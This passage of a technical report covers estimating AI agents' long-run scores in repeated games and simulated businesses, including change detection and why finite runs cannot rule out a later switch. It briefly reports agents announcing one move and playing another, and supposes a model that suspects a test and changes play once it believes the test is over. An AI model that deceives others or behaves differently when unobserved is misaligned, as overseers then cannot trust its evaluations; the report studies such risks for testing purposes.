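| 0.80 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9.5 | 7 | 29 |
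| 0.95 | 20 | 19.5 | 14 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.5 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.99654 | 289 | 289 | 200 | 865 |

When each round has a δ = 0.9 chance of being followed by another, one run in ten stops after a single round, and about half stop by round 7. Chance alone decides which runs reach round 50, so their payoffs are an unbiased sample for that round, but only about 6 of 1,000 runs get that far. At δ = 0.99, about 610 of 1,000 runs would reach round 50.

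The last row of the table is from a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which people submitted programs to play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in this report. According to Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, every run in the first tournament had the same known length, so an entrant could write a program that cooperated until the last round and then defected. For the second, Axelrod instead announced that each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which gives a median length of 200 rounds.

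Axelrod drew five run lengths in advance and used them for every pair of programs. The original report lists only four (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), but Knight and colleagues infer from the reported average of 151 that the fifth was 156. That average is only about half of the 289 rounds that the stopping rule implies, although five random draws would give an average this low about one time in eight. Because every pair played the same five lengths, no program gained an advantage by drawing longer runs than its rivals, but all the scores depend on those five draws.

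Tit-for-tat won both tournaments, but that doesn't show that the ending was unimportant, because the field of programs also changed. Axelrod (1980) explains in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the 62 entrants in the second tournament could learn from the results of the first. Five runs per pair also didn't remove sampling error. Knight and colleagues repeated the second tournament 25,000 times with the same game lengths and slightly repaired programs, and tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the time.

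### Early run lengths can change how people play

Mengel and colleagues found that the lengths of players' past runs affect how they play the next one, which should not happen if they understand the stopping rule. They analysed 103 sessions of prisoner's dilemma experiments with random stopping, in which people played a series of runs with different partners. Everyone in a session had the same sequence of run lengths.

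Mengel and colleagues called a session's early runs long if more than two thirds of the runs in its first third were at least as long as the theoretical median. In those sessions, people cooperated in the first round of about 46 percent of later runs, compared with 32 percent in the other sessions. Adjusting for payoffs and continuation probabilities reduced the difference to about 10 percentage points. As a check, they tested whether the lengths of runs late in a session were related to cooperation at its start, which those lengths could not have influenced, and found no relation.

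Their explanation is that people who experience long runs come to see cooperation as more rewarding. They fitted a learning model in which players weigh the run lengths they have experienced against the expected length, and estimated the weight on experience at 43 percent.

The run lengths that happen to be drawn can distort a comparison between known and random endings. Mengel and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which pairs of people could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Some runs lasted exactly 20 seconds, and others ended at random after an expected 20 seconds. For one group, they replaced each random length from the original experiment with its mirror image in the distribution, so that an unusually short run became an unusually long one.

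| Ending | Median length of early runs, in seconds | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20 seconds | 20.0 | 54% |
| Random, with the original lengths | 8.5 | 40% |
| Random, with the lengths reversed | 21.7 | 51% |
| Random, with new lengths for each pair | 13.5 | 47% |

The apparent effect of a random ending was therefore a drop of 14, 3 or 7 percentage points, depending on the lengths drawn. Only the 14-point drop was statistically significant. Mengel and colleagues recommend using as many different sequences of lengths as possible. A language model that starts each run with no record of earlier ones can't learn from their lengths in this way, but a model that keeps notes or a conversation history between runs might.

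### The Trust Game with six expected lengths

Yue and colleagues tested how the continuation probability, δ, affects language models in the Trust Game, their version of the prisoner's dilemma. They used six values of δ from 0.70 to 0.95, which give expected lengths of 3.3, 6.7, 10, 13.3, 16.7 and 20 rounds.

Most models earned the most per round when the expected length was about 13.3 rounds, and cooperation was also near its highest at that length. Longer expected runs helped some models and hurt others, and the ranking changed noticeably. Yue and colleagues suggest δ = 0.925, which gives 13.3 rounds, as the most balanced choice for their benchmark. They argue that shorter runs leave too little time for cooperation to develop, while longer ones tend to make play unstable. That setting may be sensible for comparing models, but a high score there is not evidence that the score is close to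 the long-run score.

The incentive to cooperate doesn't explain why some scores fell in longer runs. With the Trust Game's payoffs and an expected length of 3.3 rounds, cooperation is worthwhile if the opponent has at least a 21 percent chance of playing grim trigger. That minimum falls to 4 percent at 13.3 rounds and 3 percent at 20, so cooperation should become slightly more attractive.

Chance may account for some of the changes in ranking. In the main tournament, the best and worst of the six models were only 0.22 points per round apart, while single runs between Gemini and DeepSeek averaged anywhere from about 0 to 2. The ten published runs between those two models also had only five separately drawn lengths, because runs paired by swapping seats had the same length. Their settings include a maximum of 35 rounds. If the same limit applied at δ = 0.95, about one run in six would reach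 it, and the expected length would be 16.7 rounds instead of 20.

The prompt's wording adds another uncertainty. The prompt gave each model the value of δ and the goal of maximizing its "expected discounted cumulative payoff". Random stopping already makes later rounds count for less, so a model that allowed for the chance of stopping and also discounted future payoffs by δ would give them too little weight. At δ = 0.925, it would plan as if the expected length were about 7 rounds instead of 13.3.

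Whatever the cause, scores were still changing between expected lengths of 13.3 and 20 rounds. To estimate the long-run score, a tester would have to keep raising δ until the scores levelled off. At δ = 0.99, each run would average 100 rounds, five times the longest setting in this test.

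## Do AI agents keep playing the same way in long runs?

AI agents often change how they play during a long run, even when nobody has told them when the game will end. Language models adjust to one another within ten rounds. In simulated businesses that last for months, some models perform steadily for a long time and then lose nearly everything in a few days. An average over a run describes later play only if play has stopped changing, so a tester should check for change within the run before relying on the average.

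### Three patterns in ten rounds

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five copies of one model play six games, with 20 runs of 10 rounds for each model and game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then made its real move, which could differ from the announcement. The prompts didn't give the number of rounds, so knowing when the game would end can't explain changes in play. The table shows the average payoff per agent in three cases.

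| Round | GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | GPT-5.2, El Farol bar | Claude Opus 4.6, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.70 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.65 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | −1.40 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 2.00 | −1.45 | 5.47 |
| 5 | 2.00 | −1.85 | 5.64 |
| 6 | 2.00 | −0.40 | 5.76 |
| 7 | 2.00 | −1.45 | 5.86 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 5.95 |
| 9 | 2.00 | −2.70 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 6.07 |
| Average | 2.00 | −0.88 | 5.59 |

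In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. The GPT-5.2 agents all ordered the expensive dish in every round, so their payoff stayed the same throughout.

In the El Farol game, each agent either goes to a bar or stays at home. An agent that goes gains 10 if fewer than half the group go and loses 5 otherwise. The payoff fluctuates from round to round, but it averages −0.95 over the first five rounds and −0.80 over the last five. If each agent went half the time, a one-round average over 20 groups would have a standard error of about 0.8, so chance can explain much of the fluctuation.

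In the public goods game, Claude's groups contributed more over time. The game works like the ones described earlier, with 5 tokens per agent in each round and a multiplier of 1.5, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. The groups contributed essentially nothing in the first two rounds and about 2.1 tokens per agent in the tenth. Their average payoff over the ten rounds was 5.59, almost half a point below their payoff in round 10. Payoffs were rising more slowly by then, but ten rounds are too few to tell where they would have stopped. If each further gain were four fifths of the one before, the payoff would level off at about 6.35, compared with 7.50 if every agent contributed all its tokens.

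A third model, Llama 4 Maverick, moved the other way in the same game, from 5.99 in round 1 to 5.21 in round 10. A tester who stopped after seven rounds would have ranked Llama above Claude, but an eighth round would have reversed the order.

Agents' behaviour can change while their payoff stays flat. Claude's groups also earned almost exactly 2.00 in every round of the diner's dilemma, but the share of agents that didn't order what they had announced fell from 100 percent in round 1 to 6 percent in round 2, then varied between 12 and 28 percent. The payoff hardly moved because nearly all the agents ordered the expensive dish, whatever they had announced. Testers should track moves and messages as well as payoffs.

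### Why play changes

One cause is adaptation to the other players. In the public goods game, Claude's agents rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5 after each round, and the average rose from 1.00 to 4.19 as contributions grew. A growing record of play probably doesn't explain this, because each agent carried forward only a trust score and a short comment about each of the others. Shi and colleagues caution that such changes in a model's honesty could reflect habits triggered by the prompt rather than strategic learning. A tester could check whether the agent is adapting to the others by replacing the other four players with programs that never change, since any remaining trend would have to come from the agent itself.

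A second possible cause is the length of the history. Because a language model has a maximum input length, the software around it has to drop or summarize old rounds in a long run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which a model runs a simulated vending machine, is an early test of this. Every model had some runs that broke down. Typically the model misread its situation, for example by wrongly believing that an order had arrived, and then repeated irrelevant actions or gave up. But the breakdowns were not directly linked to full memory, since the models generally stopped making progress well after their memory had filled up.

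Mistakes can also accumulate, because a bad decision leaves the agent in a worse position for later ones. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models each run 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of them were not selling at all. It bought 80 more units of one product when the warehouse already held 2,158. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out stock it didn't have on day 163, corrected the error, and made the same error again five days later.

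These two causes are hard to tell apart in an ordinary run, because the history grows as the mistakes accumulate. The tester can separate them by starting a fresh copy of the model from the position on, say, day 150, without the history. If the fresh copy does well, the history was probably the problem, but if it also struggles, the cause was probably the position.

Memory carried between games is a fourth cause. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 consecutive games of Avalon, in which a secret minority tries to sabotage the group's missions. The agents received new random roles in each game and learned everyone's roles at the end. Each agent then wrote notes on itself and the others, which it could consult in later games.

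By game 20, two of the agents, Alice and Diana, had received the most words of praise in these notes, and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana were put on mission teams 150 times, and Bob and Eve 103 times. The gap was still 38 percent after Ellawela excluded cases where leaders picked themselves. By game 35, some agents were warning the group not to rely on past games, since a trusted player might have drawn an evil role this time.

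All five agents were the same model, so the gap can't reflect a difference in skill between models. If it grew out of early games, another set of 50 games might favour different agents. Some of the gap may also be due to the agents' names, which stayed the same throughout. Because the agents retained their memories, the 50 games are closer to one long run than to 50 independent ones. Estimating how such agents do on average requires several series, each starting with empty memories.

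### Do the breakdowns of 2025 persist?

The strongest current models seem to avoid breakdowns in long runs, at least in the vending-machine test. *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to the 2025 benchmark, lasts a simulated year, starts each model with $500 and scores it by its final bank balance. According to a record of a talk about the benchmark (AI Engineer, 2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed there. On a version of Andon Labs' leaderboard from before GPT-6 Sol was added, GPT-6 Astra scored $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs and Claude Opus 5 scored $11,182 ± $2,094.

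These figures suggest that none of the top five models in that version had a run that collapsed. If one run in five had ended near zero, the standard error would be at least a quarter of the average, and the standard deviation would be larger still. Each model's reported ± figure is less than a quarter of its average, which rules out such a run if the figure is either the standard error or the standard deviation.

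An agent can still score low without breaking down. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, second only to GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model treated the run as a possible test and a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, and it ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices.

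Agents still collapse in other business tests. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in each market for 500 simulated days. The companies were run by language models or, in some markets, by a fixed program called Rule. Of the 192 companies that models ran in the main tests, 16 went bankrupt. Doubao Seed 1.8 ran nine of those, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran none.

Some companies collapsed with almost no warning in their cash balances. One Doubao company still had $467,000 of its initial $500,000 after 105 days, an average loss of about $310 a day. At that rate it would have stayed solvent to the end. It then raised its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each, although a company at the starting capacity can ship only 60 units a day. The next day's orders reduced its cash to $57, and it was bankrupt on day 110. A DeepSeek V4 Pro company raised its development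 and marketing budgets to a combined $138,000 a day on day 35 and was bankrupt on day 38. The tools take amounts in cents, so a factor-of-100 error is one possible explanation.

Long conversations can't explain these two failures, because CEO Arena erases the conversation every seven days and the model starts the next week with its own notes and a factual briefing. Both companies failed within a week of a single decision, before the model had a chance to correct it. Such a failure resembles a rare event in a random agent's play more than gradual drift, and a short run will usually miss it.

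*AutoVend* shows a slower decline. All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, but in 13 of them assets grew more slowly on days 136–165 than on days 16–45. If the runs were independent and growth were as likely to speed up as to slow down, 13 or more of the 15 would slow down in only about 0.4 percent of tests. But all the runs used the same simulated calendar and weather, which could have slowed them all. The comparison therefore shows that early growth overstated later growth in this test, but it doesn't establish that the models' decisions got worse.

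### How much long runs differ

Standings can change late in a run. An Andon Labs chart reproduced by AI Engineer shows GPT-5.5 overtaking Claude Fable 5 towards the end of the simulation. In CEO Arena, Claude Sonnet 5 ran a company in each of two matched markets with different rivals. One company took in $307,000 more revenue than the other over 370 days but went bankrupt on day 371, while the other survived.

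Yan and colleagues also ran the same nine markets three times with identical economic conditions. The table shows six of the nine agents. Each score is the agent's average final profit or loss over eight markets, in thousands of dollars. The agent's rank among all nine is in brackets.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 (1) | 55 (1) | 105 (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 (2) | 17 (3) | 67 (2) |
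| Qwen 3.8 Max | −20 (3) | 26 (2) | −52 (4) |
| Rule | −62 (4) | −55 (4) | −50 (3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −106 (5) | −79 (5) | −149 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −318 (8) | −176 (8) | −195 (8) |

Each score summarizes up to 4,000 simulated days, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's score ranges from 17 to 87, and Qwen makes a profit in one run and losses in the other two. Rule faced the same changing rivals, but its score varies by only 12, which suggests that most of the variation in the other scores comes from the models' own decisions. The ranking at the top and bottom is fairly stable, but one 500-day run per market would not be enough to tell whether Qwen makes money.

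Some of the late change in this test is a response to the approaching end of the run rather than drift. The models knew how many days were left, and in one run GPT-6 Astra stopped ordering stock on day 490 so that it could sell what it had before the end.

### Looking for change in a single run

The simplest check is a plot of the running average, but that average responds slowly to changes late in a run. If an agent's payoff rises by 1 point after round 80 of a 100-round run, the running average rises by only 0.2 by the end. A plot of the average for each block of 20 rounds shows the full rise. With independent payoffs and a standard deviation of 1, each block average has a standard error of 0.22, so a 1-point change would be easy to see.

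A more formal check compares an early segment with a late one, after dropping any obvious start-up rounds. For two halves of a run of T rounds, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about

√(v/(T/2) + v/(T/2)) = 2√(v/T),

where v is the variance per round after allowing for dependence between rounds, as before. The tester signals a change if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of catching a real shift, the shift must be about 2.8 standard errors.

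In a 100-round run with independent payoffs and a standard deviation of 1, as for a fair random player in matching pennies, the standard error is 0.2, so the tester can reliably detect only shifts of at least 0.56. In matching pennies, a shift of 0.56 is a rise in the win rate from 50 to 78 percent. The tester would usually miss a rise from 50 to 60 percent.

The check is weaker when rounds depend on each other. The table gives exact results for 100 rounds when the correlation between two rounds falls by the same factor with each further round that separates them. The second row uses 0.21, the day-to-day correlation that *AutoVend* takes from real vending machine sales. The last row matches the pair of players described earlier who switch together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

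| Correlation between neighbouring rounds | Difference that signals a change | Shift detected 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 2.07 |

The switching pair earns either 1 or 3 per round, so its average can't shift by more than 2. A 100-round run therefore can't reliably detect any change in how that pair plays. A tester who ignored the correlation and used the threshold of 0.39 would report a change in more than half of the runs where nothing had changed.

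These figures assume that the tester knows v. A tester who estimates v from batch means should compare each batch with the average of its own half of the run. If the tester uses the average of the whole run instead, a real shift between the halves inflates the estimate of v, which makes the shift harder to detect.

Detecting a shift takes far more rounds than estimating an average. With independent payoffs and a standard deviation of 1, about 384 rounds are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1, but reliably detecting a shift of 0.1 between the two halves takes about 3,100. Comparing halves is also less sensitive to a change that comes late or gradually. A shift after round 80 of 100 affects only 20 of the 50 rounds in the second half, so it must be 1.4 points for the same chance of detection. Choosing the dividing line after looking at the data would make the shift easier to find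 but produce more false alarms.

### False alarms and delay

Repeated checking causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester expects an agent to win half its rounds of matching pennies and checks its average every ten rounds. A single check with a margin of 1.96 standard errors gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Ten such checks give at least one false alarm in about 19 percent of runs.

A sequential test allows the tester to check after every round. One kind works like a bet. The tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the agent wins and by 0.8 whenever it loses, and signals a change if the stake reaches 20. While the agent still has an even chance in every round, the stake stays the same on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however long play continues. If the agent wins 60 percent of rounds from the start, the alarm comes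 after about 150 rounds on average. At 70 percent it takes about 50. Setting the threshold at 100 instead of 20 reduces the risk of a false alarm to 1 percent but lengthens the first of these delays to about 230 rounds. (A second stake with the two factors swapped would catch a fall in the win rate.)

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off among players who agree to choose their moves at random with fixed probabilities. Each player sees the others' moves but not the probabilities behind them, so the players test whether the moves fit the agreement and stop cooperating for good if the test fails. A false alarm ends cooperation between honest players, while a long delay in detecting cheating lets the cheat profit.

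They compare two tests. The first runs continuously, like the bet above. It limits the risk of a false alarm over an endless game and has a finite expected delay in detecting a deviation, but its guarantees cover only players who deviate in the same way throughout. The second divides play into fixed-length batches and tests each one separately. It can handle deviations that change over time, but it doesn't limit the risk of a false alarm over the whole game.

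Both weaknesses matter when testing for late change. If the agent wins exactly half of its first 100 rounds, the stake in the betting test shrinks to 0.13. If its win rate then rises to 60 percent, the change takes about 250 more rounds to detect, instead of 150. Batches avoid this problem because each starts afresh. But if each batch has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, 20 batches produce at least one false alarm in 64 percent of runs where the agent's play doesn't change. Reducing the risk to 0.25 percent per batch brings the total down to about 5 percent, but with batches of 50 rounds, it also raises the smallest shift that a batch reliably detects from 0.40 to 0.55.

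The players in Capitaine and colleagues' model know the agreed proportions in advance, but a tester usually has to estimate an agent's normal play from its early rounds. An error in that estimate can later look like a change in play. For example, a betting test that assumes a 50 percent win rate will eventually report a change in an agent that has always won 55 percent of its rounds.

If the tester finds a change, the rounds before it are no longer good evidence about the long-run score. A 10,000-round run with a change at round 9,000 has only 1,000 useful rounds, so its margin of error is about three times as wide as it would be if all 10,000 were useful.

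## Can any finite run rule out a later change?

A finite run that shows no change can't rule out a later one. However long the run, another agent could produce the same run and then play differently. The tester therefore has to make an assumption about the agent that limits later changes, or estimate something weaker than the long-run score.

### Two agents with the same record

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperates in every round, and averages 3 points. It could be an agent that always cooperates, whose long-run score is 3, or one that cooperates for exactly 1,000 rounds and then always defects, whose long-run score is 1. Both agents produce identical runs, so any method of analysing the run gives them the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least 1 point for one of them.

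The argument works for every run length T. Take any agent, and let a second agent copy it through round T and follow another rule from then on. If U is the second agent's average payoff since the switch, its average over N rounds is

A(N) = [T × A(T) + (N − T) × U] / N.

As N grows, the share of the first T rounds shrinks to zero, so only U matters. If the opponent may change too, U can approach any value from 0 to 5, because the players can repeat any mix of outcomes. No estimate can therefore guarantee an error below 2.5. A tester can guarantee an error of at most 2.5 without playing any rounds, by guessing the middle of the range.

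Knowing the opponent's rule narrows the range of possible long-run scores. The score lies between 1 and 3 against tit-for-tat, and between 0 and 1 against a constant defector. Every agent's long-run score is zero against a fair random player in matching pennies, so a late change makes no difference there.

More runs of the same length can't rule out a later change, because they all stop at round T. No statistical test on these runs can distinguish two random agents that use the same probabilities through round T, since each possible record is as likely from one agent as from the other.

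Even when a quantity can only rise, a finite run can't rule out a later change. Avigad, Dean and Rute (2011), in *Metastable convergence theorems*, consider sequences that never fall and stay between 0 and 1. Every such sequence eventually settles, but it can stay at 0 for any finite number of rounds and then climb to 1. Suppose we divide the first 2,048 rounds into 11 stretches, from round 1 to 2, 2 to 4, and so on up to 1,024 to 2,048. The sequence must rise by less than 0.1 in at least one stretch, because its total rise can't exceed 1. A quiet stretch in which the number of rounds doubles is therefore only weak evidence that the sequence has settled, since every such sequence has one.

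### Why steady play is not enough

An agent that changes its rule at a fixed round may seem artificial, so suppose instead that play is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that the probability of any pattern of payoffs doesn't depend on when the tester starts watching. Ergodic means that different runs can't settle at different scores. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, the average payoff in almost every run then approaches the same long-run score as the run gets longer. That score is the average payoff over all the states of play, weighted by how often each occurs.

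The theorem doesn't specify how long a run must be. The pair of players described earlier switch together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, with a 5 percent chance of switching after each round. If that chance is instead one in a million, and the pair is equally likely to start in either state, play is still stationary and ergodic, and the long-run score is still 2. But 99.9 percent of 1,000-round runs contain no switch, so they average exactly 3 or 1. Achieving a margin of 0.1 takes about 384 million rounds, compared with 7,300 for the original pair.

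For that pair, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Ulrich Krengel proved in 1978 that for some stationary processes it shrinks more slowly. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner, 2007) restates the result. Suppose we have an ergodic process and choose any bound on the error that shrinks to zero, however slowly, such as one that allows an error of one half after 100 rounds and one sixth after a million. We can always divide the states of the process into two groups, with a payoff of 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so that the error exceeds the bound by a factor that grows without limit.

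Ryzhikov (2025), in *Slow convergence almost everywhere of ergodic averages*, constructs such payoffs in layers. In a prisoner's dilemma version, two players might earn 3 per round except during rare, long stretches of mutual defection, when they earn 1. The first layer of stretches covers 10 percent of all rounds, and each stretch lasts a million rounds. Almost 90 percent of 1,000-round runs miss these stretches and average 3, although the long-run score is 2.8. A second layer covers another 5 percent of rounds in stretches of a trillion rounds each, which lowers the long-run score to 2.7. A run long enough to sample the first layer will usually miss the second, and further layers continue the pattern. Ryzhikov shows that the error can stay almost constant from run length N to N^(N^N). For N = 10, the upper run length is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

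The speed of convergence also depends on what the tester averages. *The full diapason of convergence rates of Birkhoff averages for ergodic flows* (2026) shows that, in continuous time, averages of different quantities from a single process can converge at anything from the fastest possible rate to an arbitrarily slow one. The score may therefore settle slowly even if the cooperation rate settles quickly.

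Avigad and colleagues prove that a computable description of an ergodic process and its payoffs is enough to calculate how many rounds will bring the typical error below a chosen limit. But a tester usually has only the agent's moves, and for a large language model the calculation is impractical.

### Limited memory

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* that an agent with a finite number of internal states must eventually return to a state it has already been in. An agent with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states. Suppose it uses no randomness and receives the same input every round, for example because its opponent always cooperates. Its states then repeat in a cycle, and by round 2^b it has been in every state it will ever reach, so if it hasn't switched by then, it never will.

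| Memory | Rounds that rule out a switch | Time at five seconds per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 85 minutes |
| 14 bits | 16,384 | 23 hours |
| 20 bits | about 1.05 million | 61 days |
| 32 bits | about 4.3 billion | 680 years |

An agent needs only 14 bits to delay a switch until round 10,000, as in the earlier example. Real programs have far more memory than any row of this table lists, so the bound is useful only if the tester restricts what the agent can remember. For example, the tester could show a language model only the last three rounds, without a round number. Suppose the model always gives the same reply to the same text. If it cooperates after seeing three rounds of mutual cooperation, it will keep cooperating for as long as its opponent does, because its input will stay the same.

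The bound fails if the input changes. A grim trigger player looks the same as a constant cooperator until its opponent defects. A date or round number in the prompt also counts as a changing input. The bound also fails if the agent can act randomly. An agent with one bit of memory can switch with a chance of one in a billion per round, so the switch takes a billion rounds on average.

### A constant chance of switching

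Suppose the agent has the same unknown chance p of switching in every round, independently of earlier rounds. The probability that it gets through T rounds without switching is (1 − p)^T. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/T, so a run of T rounds without a switch rules out only larger values of p at 95 percent confidence.

Specialists in drug safety call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. If 300 patients took the drug, the risk could still be as high as 1 percent.

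If an agent has the same chance of switching strategy in every round and doesn't switch in T rounds, then with 95 percent confidence its chance of switching in the next N rounds is at most about 3N/T. Keeping that bound to 5 percent requires a run of about 60N rounds.

| Rounds without a switch | Largest chance of switching per round | Further rounds covered at 5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0 |
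| 100 | 3% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 171 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | about 1,000 |

A run of 1,000 unchanged rounds thus covers only the next 17. Over the next 1,000 rounds, the same confidence bound allows up to a 95 percent chance of a switch. These figures are cautious. A tester who starts by assuming that all values of p are equally likely needs about 19N rounds instead of 60N, but has to justify that assumption.

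However long the run, the upper limit on p stays above zero, and an agent with any constant chance of switching in each round will eventually switch. Assuming a constant chance therefore supports claims about the next N rounds but not about the long-run score.

If the chance of a change is the same in every round, ten runs of 1,000 rounds are as informative as one run of 10,000. But if the agent counts rounds, those ten runs contain no evidence about what it will do in round 1,001. The assumption of a constant chance also fails for a model that suspects it is being tested, since it may switch only when it believes the test is over.

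Doubts about whether tests are independent can reduce confidence in a system even when every test passes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes independence with a sceptic who allows for the worst case. At first, both gain confidence from failure-free tests at almost the same rate. With more such tests, the first assessor's confidence approaches certainty, while the sceptic's peaks and then falls towards zero. This is probably because an unbroken record can come from either a reliable system or tests so closely related that they all repeat the same result.

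### Discounting and a known period of use

A discounted score limits the effect of a late change without any assumption about the agent. The rounds after round k have a combined weight of δ^k. For δ = 0.99, the rounds after round 459 have less than 1 percent of the weight, so even the largest possible change moves the score by less than 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma. The remaining weight falls below 1 percent after round 44 for δ = 0.9 and after round 4,603 for δ = 0.999.

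Longer runs hardly reduce the remaining sampling error, because discounting gives the early rounds most of the weight. For a fair random player in matching pennies, the discounted average from one run at δ = 0.99 has a standard error of 0.07 at any length beyond a few hundred rounds. Averaging two runs of 459 rounds reduces the 95 percent margin of error to 0.1.

A known period of use works in a similar way. If an agent will play M rounds in total and the tester has seen the first T, the average over all M rounds can differ from the average so far by at most

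(M − T)/M × R,

where R is again the payoff range. Suppose an agent has averaged 3 over the first 900 of 1,000 rounds. The last 100 can bring its final average down to 2.7 or up to 3.2, but no further. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 in every case takes 980 of the 1,000 rounds.

This bound applies only if the tester watches the period of use. If the agent first plays a test and then starts over with its users, the tester has seen none of the rounds that count, so the bound is the full payoff range.

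### Settled behaviour and settled performance

In the examples so far, a late switch changed both the agent's moves and its score. Abel and colleagues define convergence separately for behaviour and performance.

To measure whether behaviour has converged, they count the internal states an agent needs to produce all its future moves. This number can fall over time but never rise, and behaviour has converged when it can fall no further. An agent that cooperates for 9,999 rounds and then always defects needs thousands of states at the start to count the rounds, but only one after the switch.

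For performance, they compare the agent's expected future payoffs at two times when it is in the same internal state. The largest such difference also can't increase over time, and performance has converged when that difference stops shrinking. If it reaches zero, the agent's internal state is enough to predict its performance.

An agent's behaviour and its performance can converge at different times. For example, an agent with a single state might repeat the same action forever while its environment gives a reward of 0 for the first ten steps and 1 from then on. Its behaviour has converged from the start, but its performance converges only after ten steps. The same happens when an agent that always cooperates meets an opponent that defects for ten rounds and then cooperates. The order is reversed if every action gives a reward of 0 and the agent alternates between two actions for ten steps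 before settling on one. Its behaviour then converges only after ten steps, although its performance has converged from the start.

A long-run score depends on settled performance, which settled behaviour alone doesn't guarantee because the opponent may still change. A tester who plans to use the agent against other opponents also needs to know about its behaviour, since two rules that earn the same payoff against one opponent may earn different payoffs against another. No finite run can confirm that either performance or behaviour has converged, because both definitions cover every possible future. If the change in either example came after ten million steps instead of ten, the first million would show no sign of it.

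### What a test based on limit averages can establish

Some theorists avoid the problem of finite runs by letting a test continue forever. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studies a decision-maker, such as a government, and an adviser, such as the opposition. In every round the decision-maker picks one of several options and the adviser recommends one, but only the payoff of the decision-maker's choice is observed. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more. The test scores each round and picks a winner by the long-run average score. Both players care only about winning.

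If the two players choose at the same time, such a test can identify the better-informed player. With two options, the decision-maker's score is the payoff when the choices match and the negative of the payoff when they differ. If one player sees the other's choice first, no test of this type works in every case.

The successful test changes how the decision-maker plays. Suppose both players know that one option has a payoff of 9 and the other a payoff of 1. The decision-maker's best strategy for winning the test is to pick the better option only 10 percent of the time, which makes its choices harder to match or avoid profitably. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed player can guarantee the decision-maker more than half of the payoff it could have earned. The agent's average score in such a test would therefore be a poor estimate of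 its score outside the test.

Another version of the test stops after T rounds. The decision-maker wins if its total score is at least −T^(3/4), and the stated chance of picking the better-informed player is at least 1 − e^(−√T). This is consistent with the argument about two agents with the same record, because the result concerns only which player is better informed during those T rounds. It also assumes that this player has an advantage of at least some fixed size in every round. It doesn't cover later rounds, when the other player could become the better informed.

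The size of that advantage also matters, because the formula can hold only for runs long enough for the test to detect it. If a better-informed adviser lowers the decision-maker's score by 0.1 per round on average, the expected total doesn't fall below the threshold until after round 10,000. After 100 rounds, the expected total is −10 and the threshold is about −32, so the test would usually pick the wrong player.

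### Bounded claims and repeated measurement

Nobody will use an agent for infinitely many rounds, so a tester may need only a claim about the near future, renewed as more evidence arrives. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose this approach for self-driving vehicles. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles, so showing with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A more modest claim might be that a fleet has a 90 percent chance of causing no accidents over the next year.

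Assessors calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much longer a fleet of vehicles can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an accepted limit. Every accident-free period extends the horizon, although a growing fleet also uses it up faster. The assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, without having to specify how likely every possible accident rate is, and the method uses the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

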